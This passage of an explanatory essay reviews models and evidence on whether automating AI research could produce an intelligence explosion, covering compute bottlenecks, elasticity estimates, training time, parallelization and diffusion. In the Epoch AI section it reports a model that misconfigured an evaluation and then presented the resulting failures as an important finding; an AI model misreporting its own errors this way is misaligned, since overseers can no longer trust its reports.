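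Artificial researchers also need chips to run on. Inference Magazine argues that if their ideas were only as good as those of the best human researchers, a company should run no copies, because each copy would take chips away from experiments. How much this matters depends on how much compute each copy uses. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the leading company uses 35 per cent of its compute for experiments and only 5 to 10 per cent to run its artificial researchers.

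### How far extra researchers can stretch the same chips

Economists usually describe the trade-off with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = (γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

*F* is research effort, *K* is research compute and *L* is labour. Each is measured relative to today, so it starts at 1. The weight γ (gamma) is the importance of compute in today's mix, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution.

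Erdil and Barnett used an elasticity of 0.7, which the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval had estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing. That makes ρ about −0.43. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as the number of researchers rises, so with compute fixed at 1, *F* approaches γ^(1/ρ). If compute and labour start with equal weight, this limit is 0.5^(−2.33), or about 5. An unlimited number of researchers would therefore do only about five times as much research as today's staff.

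The limit depends heavily on the starting weights. Unlimited researchers multiply research effort by only 2.6 if compute has a weight of two-thirds, but by 13 if it has a weight of one-third.

The weights change as companies buy chips. When the elasticity is below 1, the input that grows faster loses weight because the other input becomes scarcer. Suppose compute and labour once had equal weight and compute per researcher has since grown tenfold. At an elasticity of 0.7, the weight of compute would have fallen to about 27 per cent, and unlimited researchers could now raise research effort about 21-fold. The compute available to AI researchers has grown far more than tenfold, so if 0.7 were the right value, labour should be scarce by now and companies should be spending a falling share of their research budgets on compute.

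The share has risen instead. Either researchers and compute replace each other more easily than labour and capital do in manufacturing, or raw compute is the wrong thing to count.

### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested both possibilities. They used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. They assume that a company does its research as cheaply as it can, so it buys more compute per employee when chips get cheaper relative to staff. The size of that response is the elasticity. If compute per employee rises by 2 per cent each time wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, the elasticity is 2.

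In the first model, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and raw compute is 2.58. If that is right, researchers could easily replace compute, and a shortage of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion.

In their second model, research progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. They calculate this number by dividing research compute by training compute. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

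A made-up example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose chips become four times cheaper relative to wages, companies give each employee 16 times as much compute, and the largest training runs also use 16 times as much. If we count raw compute, use rises 16-fold as the price falls fourfold, so the elasticity is 2. If we count large experiments, each employee has as many as before, although an experiment now costs four times as much relative to wages. The higher price has not led companies to replace experiments with people, so the elasticity is 0.

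The data are weak, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. Their staff counts include people who do no research, and they filled in many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio the press had reported for OpenAI in 2024. A wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but a changing ratio could distort both. The second estimate is especially vulnerable, because assuming a constant ratio implies that each company could run the same number of large experiments every year.

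They also repeated the analysis in several ways. The second model always gave a result close to zero or below it, but the first model's results varied more. Using only the years from 2020 onwards lowered its elasticity to 1.49, with a margin of error that includes values below 1. Calculating the price of compute differently lowered it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe all these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, while 2.58 is above it.

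The table applies the formula to these values, with the stock of chips fixed and equal weights at the start. It shows the factor by which research effort rises.

| Elasticity | Source | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, large experiments (rounded up from −0.10) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | American manufacturing | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
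| 0.89 | Whitfill and Wu, raw compute with other chip prices | 2.9 | 7.3 | 16 | 325 |
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | 4.6 | 35 | 330 | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu also derive the condition for an explosion at each elasticity. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition does not depend on compute, and an explosion requires only that *r* exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by the weight of labour must exceed 1. With the published *r* of 1.89 for language models, that weight would have to be more than 53 per cent.

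If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning each discovery makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think a negative β is implausible because even a fixed team of people would then be enough to produce an explosion.

These conditions describe what happens in the very long run, and an elasticity just below 1 can have little effect before then. At an elasticity of 0.89, the ceiling is 325 times today's research effort, and software might reach its physical limits before research effort reaches that ceiling. An elasticity near zero would rule out even a short burst of faster progress.

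### Whether experiments must grow with the models

Both estimates can be right about the past and still imply opposite futures, depending on whether experiments need to be nearly as large as the models they are meant to improve. Chan and colleagues think that if they do, the available data count against a software intelligence explosion, but they find the evidence unclear on how large useful experiments need to be.

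Chan and colleagues point out that more efficient software doesn't by itself remove the bottleneck. Suppose a new method halves the computation needed to train any given model. A company can then repeat its old experiments with half the chips, but it can also train a frontier model that would previously have needed twice as many chips. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to that model, they will still need as many chips as before. Efficiency gains do help with research that can stay small. For example, a researcher can test a more efficient way of running an existing model without training a new one.

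Researchers can also extrapolate from small experiments. They train a series of small models, plot how performance improves with size, and extend the line. If a training run a thousandth the size of the largest one is informative enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. But Whitfill and Wu show that a constant advantage like this does not change the condition for an explosion. It increases the number of experiments once, and then extra researchers run into the same limit. The limit would keep rising only if AI researchers became steadily better than people at extrapolating.

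Extrapolation has also misled companies. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training data. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should use much more data than the rule recommended. Later researchers attributed the mistake partly to the small models used in the 2020 experiments.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined how often improvements depend on scale. They started from an estimate that algorithms for language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same performance. Most components saved less than half the computation. Together, the improvements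 they tested made a small model only 7.9 times more efficient, although multiplying the separate gains had suggested 21.7 times. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested brought the total to about 76 times, far below 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing progress when they compared designs at different sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM after 2017. It needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. They extended this trend to the largest training runs of 2023 and estimated a 352-fold advantage there. Correcting the 2020 rule cut the computation needed at that scale by a further factor of 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at any size cut it by a factor of 2.6.

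The product is about 3,400. Measured in doublings, 88 per cent of it comes from the new design and the corrected rule, which both help more as models grow.

If this is right, much of what looks like progress in algorithms came from buying more chips. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of transformers that share one design but use more computation each year. Their algorithms appear to improve by about 63 per cent a year when compared with the LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. On a fixed stock of chips, this source of apparent progress would disappear, and *r* would be lower than the published values.

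The evidence for the size of the effect is less secure. The largest transformer in these experiments had about 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, whereas leading models have many billions. Gundlach and colleagues therefore extrapolate a very long way from small runs, and the reliability of doing so is disputed. When they varied the estimated trend by a quarter, the two changes still accounted for most of the gains, but the exact multipliers could change a good deal. The estimates also leave out everything after 2023, including the methods behind reasoning models.

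The transformer was already several times more efficient in small models, so a company with few chips would have picked the right design but underestimated how good it was. Gundlach and colleagues warn that other algorithms might do worse than their rivals in small models and better in large ones, so small experiments would lead researchers to discard them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that algorithms may have favoured large scale because compute was growing. Researchers who expected a fixed number of chips might have looked for different improvements and found them.

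Chan and colleagues point out that some discoveries need no experiments. A mathematician can prove, for example, that a new method of multiplying large tables of numbers gives the right answer in fewer steps. Nobody has a way to prove that a new training method will produce a more capable model, so reasoning alone can probably replace experiments in only part of AI research, such as finding faster ways to do the calculations inside a model.

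### Training time

Some experiments take a long time no matter how many a company can run at once. Chan and colleagues report that training a leading model can take three months or more. A company can partly avoid the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run, or by using methods that reach the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

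Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies how such waits affect the feedback loop. The central quantity is the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one improved AI system to the next one it helps to build. Most models of an intelligence explosion assume that improvements feed back continuously, but in reality they arrive in steps, and this changes the mathematics.

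If each generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number fit into a year. Each makes a finite improvement, so progress can never become infinite in a finite time, but it can still be extremely fast. Suppose every generation takes three months, and the first doubles efficiency, the second quadruples it, the third multiplies it by 8 and the fourth by 16. After a year, efficiency has risen about a thousandfold.

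For progress to become infinite in a finite time, generation times have to shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite. If they are 1 month, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, they shrink towards zero but their sum is infinite. If the first is 1 month and each one after that is half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two months. Ord shows that the size of each improvement hardly matters by comparison, because even small gains are enough if they add up without limit and the generation times shrink fast enough.

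In Chan and colleagues' example, software quality doubles nine times in 17 months, and progress becomes ten times faster. Each doubling from the third on takes less than three months. If each doubling needed its own three-month training run, the third and all later ones would take three months. The nine doublings would then take 29 months, and progress would never be more than 1.5 times as fast as at the start. For progress to become ten times faster with a new system every three months, each system would have to be about 100 times as efficient as the one before.

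That calculation is too pessimistic for improvements that need no new training run. Ord notes that the loop can take anywhere from seconds, for an AI system that rewrites the software around a model, to decades, for inventing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines. But the fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so their gains probably run out soon if the model stays the same. Ord thinks AI will most plausibly shorten the generation time until it reaches a floor, after which progress will continue at a fast but steady exponential rate and eventually level off.

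This means that several months of rising growth rates are poor evidence that the rates will keep rising. It does not refute most takeoff forecasters, who never expected infinite progress. Ord recommends that governments consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

AI research can put its results to use much sooner than most other research. In the American economy, the clearest effects of government research on productivity appeared 8 to 15 years after the money was spent. An AI company can use a better model in its own research within months, and sometimes within days. Economy-wide R&D is therefore a poor guide to how soon AI research brings results, even if the need for tests slows both.

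### How many researchers can work at once

The number of researchers who can usefully work at the same time is also limited. Under the standard equation, which has no such limit, a company with enough researchers could make any amount of progress overnight. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. In his example, a factory that makes robots cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it hires, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably several times over.

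Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has the same problem. First, every training run includes a chain of calculations, each of which needs the result of the one before. More chips allow more runs at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten the chain. Second, researchers have to avoid duplicating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. A company can get better at this, for example by using Anthropic's agent teams, which let many copies of a model work together on one project. But finding ways to improve is itself a research problem and takes time.

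Trammell therefore adds the technology for dividing and recombining research work to the standard equation. Progress at any moment depends on whichever is scarcer, this technology or research effort. Three outcomes are possible after AI takes over the research.

- If the technology for working in parallel improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard prediction holds and *r* settles the matter.
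- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than AI software as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

In this model, an *r* below 1 would still rule out an explosion on fixed hardware, but an *r* above 1 no longer guarantees one. Trammell thinks research effort has usually been scarcer than coordination. If so, the historical record contains little evidence about this limit.

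AI systems that do research should be much easier to coordinate than people, because copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large but limited one-time jump in the number that can work together. For now, copies of the same model tend to share the same biases. Trammell suggests that even a large team of identical Einsteins might have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr, who thought differently. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, and he still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. He argues that nobody can forecast its timing without measuring how well research can be divided.

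### Experiments on research itself

Economists normally have to infer elasticities from prices and wages they cannot control, but AI research offers a rare chance to vary the inputs directly. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials to measure how well labour replaces compute. Such a trial could randomly assign researchers compute budgets of different sizes and have them try to improve the same model. If those with a tenth of the compute made nearly as much progress as those with the full budget, careful thought would be a good substitute for experiments. Varying the number of researchers who share a fixed budget would show where extra people, or extra copies of a model, stop helping.

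Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, with less computation. Every group would have the same amount of time, because research also slows down when the easy ideas run out, and an experimenter who let larger groups work longer would confuse that slowdown with the effects of crowding. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit on useful group size can rise.

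A test on NanoGPT would not settle the question that separates Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, because experiments on such a small model need very little compute. Extra agents could look far more useful there than they would be in research on a frontier model. To check, someone would have to repeat the test on progressively larger models and see whether agents with few chips fell further behind. Only a few companies have enough chips to do this near the frontier. Those companies already decide how much compute each research team receives, and they could assign part of it at random.

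## Whether some research tasks resist automation

AI research could run short of human labor as well as chips. If some tasks still need people, a company with a million automated researchers will have to wait for its human staff to do them, however many experiments it can run.

### Medical scientists and AI researchers

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett argue that AI will take over much of the economy's ordinary work before it can do everything a researcher does. They took the 14 tasks that O\*NET, an American survey of occupations, lists for medical scientists and guessed which ones require only abstract reasoning. They defined this as language, logic and mathematics, so it included writing reports and code.

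| Task of a medical scientist | Importance score | Abstract reasoning alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Following safety procedures with toxic materials | 92 | No |
| Evaluating the effects of drugs, gases, pesticides and microorganisms | 91 | No |
| Planning and directing studies of disease | 87 | No |
| Preparing and analysing organ, tissue and cell samples | 87 | No |
| Standardising drug doses and manufacturing procedures | 82 | Yes |
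| Developing research methods and instruments | 78 | No |
| Teaching medicine and laboratory procedures | 78 | Yes |
| Studying human and animal physiology | 77 | No |
| Writing journal articles | 75 | Yes |
| Writing grant applications | 75 | Yes |
| Investigating the causes and spread of diseases | 73 | No |
| Using equipment such as electron microscopes | 70 | No |
| Advising health departments and industry on standards | 67 | Yes |
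| Advising physicians and researchers on medical applications of science | 60 | Yes |

Only six of the 14 tasks need abstract reasoning alone, and only one of those is among the five most important. Erdil and Barnett then had the language model GPT-4.5 classify each task in 12 research occupations as needing reasoning alone, complex computer use, or physical presence. The results again suggested that much research involves physical work or managing long projects.

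Medical science is an imperfect proxy for AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers. At least three of the eight tasks marked "No" (handling toxic materials, preparing samples and operating instruments) need someone in a laboratory and have no equivalent in AI research. Most of the other five have equivalents, since AI researchers also plan studies, develop methods and investigate why things happen.

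The argument therefore holds in a weaker form. AI that could run a research project for months could probably do many other computer-based jobs too, so it might well take over IT support before AI research. But automating AI research would not require robots that can stock shelves. Erdil and Barnett's labels are also dated, because they describe what reasoning models could do in early 2025, and AI agents now operate software and complete many tasks that take a person hours.

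A better test would start from a list of the tasks in AI research itself. Anson Ho (2026) proposed such a list in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* to track how much of the work AI has taken over. Anthropic has one that, according to Tadepalli, sorts its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted by staff time, but the company has published only the totals.

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) discusses PaperBench, which tests whether AI can replicate 20 machine-learning papers and divides the job into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best system at the time replicated 21 per cent of the work. None of this work required a laboratory. The test leaves out deciding what to study, which may be harder to automate.

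### The weakest link

Suppose a project has ten steps and each takes a researcher one day. If AI does nine of them instantly, the project takes one day instead of ten. After that, only automating the tenth step saves more time. Economists call the tenth step a weak link. Tasks have weak links when the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. Charles Jones, who devised the equation for producing ideas, and Christopher Tonetti use such a model to study AI and economic growth in a 2026 paper subtitled "How weak links tame the growth explosion".

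Benjamin Jones applies the principle to research. In his model, the total research effort is

R = (∫ r(j)^θ dj)^(1/θ)

where *r(j)* is the output of task *j* and the integral runs over all tasks. The exponent θ (theta) is negative, and the further it is below zero, the more the worst-performed tasks determine the total. A θ of −1 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5.

How much AI speeds up research then depends on the share of tasks it can do, how well it does them, and θ. Jones's example assumes that machines and other non-labour costs take a third of a fixed research budget, about their share in American data. The table uses his formula to show the fastest possible progress if machines became infinitely productive at every task they do.

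| Share of people's research tasks that machines take over | Progress compared with today, elasticity 0.5 | Progress compared with today, elasticity 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 3.4 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 27 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 3,400 times |
| 99% | 22,500 times | 3.4 million times |

In this model, AI speeds up progress more by doing more of the tasks than by being extremely good at a few. At an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive machines that took over no new tasks would only slightly more than double the pace of progress. To make progress ten times faster, machines would have to take over slightly more than half of what researchers now do, however productive they were. If they took over 80 per cent, they would need to be only about ten times as productive as they are now to reach the same speed.

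Jones gives several reasons to think that θ is well below zero. In an earlier study, he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The estimates were all negative, with a median of about −1. Jones also observes that a computer can do a statistical calculation in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced millions of times faster.

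This evidence supports treating AI research like other research, but it comes from the same broad reference class as the growth record. The study with Ahmadpoor also varied the people on a team, not the machines. Jones believes superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously in fields where thinking is nearly the whole job, such as pure mathematics or software design. He thinks the gain may be modest in fields where experiments are a large part of the work, such as drug development or particle physics. AI research has something in common with both groups, because its researchers write software but need scarce chips to test it.

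### Two conditions for an explosion

Jones's figures describe a single jump in speed. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, AI has to keep reducing the share of research that only people can do. Tadepalli calculates how fast that share must fall.

The standard equation treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore distinguishes improvements in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from improvements in efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute.

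Improving only efficiency or only capability is not enough. If only efficiency improves, the number of AI researchers grows, but they increasingly wait for people to do the tasks AI can't do. If only capability improves, the same number of AI researchers are spread over more tasks, and their total output hits a limit.

Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η (eta) per cent and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by μ (mu) per cent. With λ and β as in the equation for producing ideas, and σ as the elasticity of substitution between tasks, an explosion requires both of these conditions:

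λη / β > 1

λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

The efficiency condition is the familiar threshold for *r*. Chan and colleagues assumed that AI labour grows in proportion to the technology, which sets η to 1 and leaves λ/β. The capability condition expresses the weak-link principle. When σ is low, the remaining human tasks hold research back more, so AI has to take them over faster.

Tadepalli estimates the left side of the efficiency condition at 1.07, barely above the threshold. He divides the logarithm of AI's yearly efficiency growth, about 2.5-fold, by the logarithm of yearly staff growth at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold. His efficiency figure combines four estimates that differ more than tenfold. The highest comes from the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. The lowest counts only the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues found to work equally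 well in small and large models.

Nobody has measured the share of research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli infers its growth from METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, and that the lengths of research tasks are distributed like those of METR's 96 test tasks.

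- The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software and the rest to more compute.
- On these figures, doubling research effort roughly doubles the horizon through software alone.
- Each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before.
- With σ at 0.61, that raises the most research the human staff could support, given unlimited AI labour, about 11-fold.

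An 11-fold rise is about 3.45 doublings, so the left side of the capability condition is 3.45. This is the best evidence against treating weak links as decisive, since a severe bottleneck matters less if AI removes it quickly enough. Even if σ were zero, so that no amount of one task could make up for any other, the same data would give about 1.35, which is still above the threshold.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range of plausible values. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the simulations, only the capability condition in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent, and neither in 7 per cent. He does not treat the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to span the published evidence. He says that even if the model were exactly right, the data are too noisy and too focused on past AI development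 to support a precise probability.

He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because the figure for efficiency was the lower one in 80 per cent of the simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs combined.

Tadepalli acknowledges that his model leaves out experimental compute. He divides by the growth of staff alone, so his estimates need the same correction as Ho and Whitfill's. If compute and people contributed equally to research, and compute had grown twice as fast as staff on a logarithmic scale, the efficiency figure for a fixed stock of chips would fall from 1.07 to about 0.36 and the capability figure from 3.45 to about 1.15. In the model, AI also never takes over research completely, and an AI system with better judgement than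 any person counts merely as a more efficient one. These assumptions could make an explosion look less likely than it is.

The capability estimate also depends on the assumption that a task's length determines its difficulty for AI. Some short tasks may be hard for other reasons. A researcher might need only ten minutes to see that a result is an artefact of the experiment's set-up, while AI that can write code for days might still miss it. If research contains many such tasks, the human share will shrink more slowly than the estimate implies.

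### Easy gains, then a stall

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare improving an algorithm to picking apples from a tree. People can reach every apple, though slowly. A robot picks quickly but can reach only the low ones. If *h* is the share of apples within the robot's reach, the share still on the tree is

h e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) e^(−r_H x_H)

Here *x_H* and *x_A* are spending on people and on AI agents, and *r_H* and *r_A* are how fast people and agents find apples per unit of spending. Agents appear only in the term for the low apples, so no amount of spending on them affects the high ones.

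Suppose the robot can reach 60 per cent of the apples. Working alone, it soon picks nearly all of these, leaving about 40 per cent on the tree. If people have already picked half the apples at every height, the robot can add only another 30 per cent of the original crop, but it leaves just 20 per cent on the tree. A second robot of the same height would achieve almost nothing. Cunningham and Shetty estimated very loosely that agents in March 2026 could improve a leading algorithm by as much as a professional could in a week to a month, and that running the agent twice would not double the improvement.

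Most models of automated research predict that better AI permanently speeds up progress. In this model, each new generation of AI produces a jump, after which progress returns to the speed at which people find the improvements that AI can't. The difference arises because an improvement to an algorithm only has to be found once. In Benjamin Jones's model, researchers constantly face new tasks, and AI helps with its share of them each time.

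Cunningham and Shetty's evidence comes mostly from attempts to train small language models faster. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on his training program for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by about 11 per cent. Karpathy had missed them all, but most were adjustments to settings. In a public contest to train a model as good as GPT-2, competitors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. Muon, a new training method developed by one person, saved 21 per cent. Two of the records set with AI's help saved about 1 per cent each, one by using faster library code and the other by merging two operations.

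Agents can sometimes find much larger gains. Google's AlphaEvolve sped up an important piece of the code that trains its Gemini models by 23 per cent. The evidence also dates from before April 2026, and AI models have improved since. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that AI had helped solve about fifty of the problems posed by Paul Erdős and that some six hundred remained. Tao expected the next big advance in AI to solve a few more. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. A stall may therefore last only until the next generation of models.

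Whether the jumps grow depends on how many apples hang just above the robot's reach. In another version of the model, the robot eats the apples it picks and grows taller, say by a centimetre for every ten apples. If each further centimetre of tree holds 12 apples, every gain in height leads to a larger one. If each holds 8, an initial gain of one centimetre leads to a total gain of five, and then the robot stops growing. The corresponding test for AI research is whether each doubling of agents' time horizon lets them more than double the next generation's.

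Cunningham and Shetty expect some parts of AI research to be harder to automate than others. Agents can cheaply try thousands of prompts or variations on the software around a model. Changes to how companies train a large model from scratch are expensive to test, so they may require deeper thought first. That part of AI research resembles fields where experiments are too expensive for scientists to fail often.

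The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe end for a similar reason. The parts of the software that AI cannot improve limit the overall gain. If two processes each take half of a model's computation, making one of them ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency 1.8-fold, and another tenfold improvement to the same process adds only 9 per cent. The researchers expect the largest boosts where results are easy to check, such as making finished models run faster, and smaller ones in the design of new architectures.

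They also estimate that for AI's feedback loop to sustain itself, a one-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall AI ability, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They put the actual figure at about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, so the loop is still too weak. A spurt could push the figure above 15 per cent for a time, so crossing the threshold would not show that the acceleration will last.

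### Judgement and originality

Researchers at Epoch AI, who work mostly at a computer, have tested AI on their own jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a trial in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements a human employee would have to meet.

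A manager would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work, so the models are not 65 per cent of the way to doing the job. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

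An error like this makes AI research look like other research, because a person has to find and correct it before anyone can use the result. But AI's help can also increase suddenly. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making basic charts, from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch AI has now partly automated that task. As its scores rise, AI may therefore save little work until it meets the required standard, and then save nearly all of it.

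Newer models did not meet that standard either. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met it, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Much of Epoch AI's work is writing, analysis and design, so the trial is better evidence about judgement in general than about building new models.

InnovationEval, another Epoch AI test, is closer to AI research itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of chip time for experiments, the models achieved at most 15 per cent of the gain from the human technique. This fits the view that some research tasks are out of AI's reach, but the early results cover only one technique, which human researchers might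 not have rediscovered on request either.

Other tests suggest that AI's weak points vary by field. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Hong and colleagues found nearly the opposite at Epoch AI, where models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. Hall and Myers also cite an analysis concluding that AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. If that is right, the tasks that now look hardest to automate may not stay that way for long.

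Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 described a similar sequence. AI would first speed up programming, then handle parts of a research project under human direction, and finally run whole projects alone. This is nearly the reverse of Erdil and Barnett's order, because it goes from coding to AI research without automating most other jobs in between. One participant thought that a model very good at coding would already be close to very good at AI research.

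The researchers disagreed about what would happen after that, and those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers see the newest systems at work, but they also have a stronger motive to believe in them. Only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part, and the invitations went partly to people who had published on self-improving AI, so the sample probably overrepresents those who take the idea seriously.

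Even the participants who expected full automation thought AI would at first have to wait for people to oversee it. One professor predicted that once people became the bottleneck, companies would try to remove them "by all means". How soon a company could do that depends on what the AI can do and whether the company trusts it to work unchecked.

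## Diffusion inside AI companies and across the economy

Most inventions add little to an economy until many people use them. Government research took years to raise productivity, and so did computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Fortune quoted the remark in reporting that few executives see any effect from AI in their own companies. If slow adoption also delayed AI research, the economy's record would be a good guide to its pace.

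An AI company, though, can use its own model in its research almost at once. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1 per cent or less. OpenAI evidently adopted its own tools very quickly, but the figure doesn't show how much they helped its research.

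TFP rises only when firms use an idea, so a small or late gain could come from unproductive research or from slow adoption. Algorithmic efficiency rises as soon as researchers find a better method, whether or not customers benefit.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to transform society over decades, as other normal technologies such as electricity and the internet did, while people and institutions stay in control of it.

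Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of a method, such as the large language model, from innovation, which turns the method into products. Next comes adoption, a person's or firm's decision to use a product. The last stage is diffusion in their narrow sense, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes as the changes to working processes, organisations, laws and norms that adoption requires. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go.

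Narayanan matches each stage with a different kind of evidence. Benchmarks track inventions, trials that compare people working with and without AI track products, surveys track early adoption, and economic statistics track what happens after organisations have adapted. A model's rising test scores are therefore weak evidence about its effect on the economy. He reports that 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but that it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. He estimates that this raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 per cent, which amounts to assuming that people are a quarter more productive in the hours when they use AI.

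The position has since shifted a little. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. Some people predict that superintelligent AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and others reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials, but ask whether regulators could speed up testing, for instance by allowing more of it to happen in computer simulations. On this view, delays are not a fixed property of technology, so forecasters should not simply assume that past delays will recur.

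In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor rejected scenarios of very fast AI progress. A 2026 essay announces STABL, a research organisation that will try to measure how close AI is to improving itself. Its founders think that most existing tests favour tasks with easily checked answers and that AI does much worse on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

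Those rejections are evidence about what AI can do, and would matter even if every company adopted AI tomorrow. The argument about adoption concerns what happens outside the laboratory. A hospital that takes ten years to trust an AI system delays the benefit to its patients, but the developer can still build a better system in the meantime. Slow adoption can hold back AI research only if the research needs something that users supply, such as money or practice on real tasks.

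### Whether AI has to learn on the job

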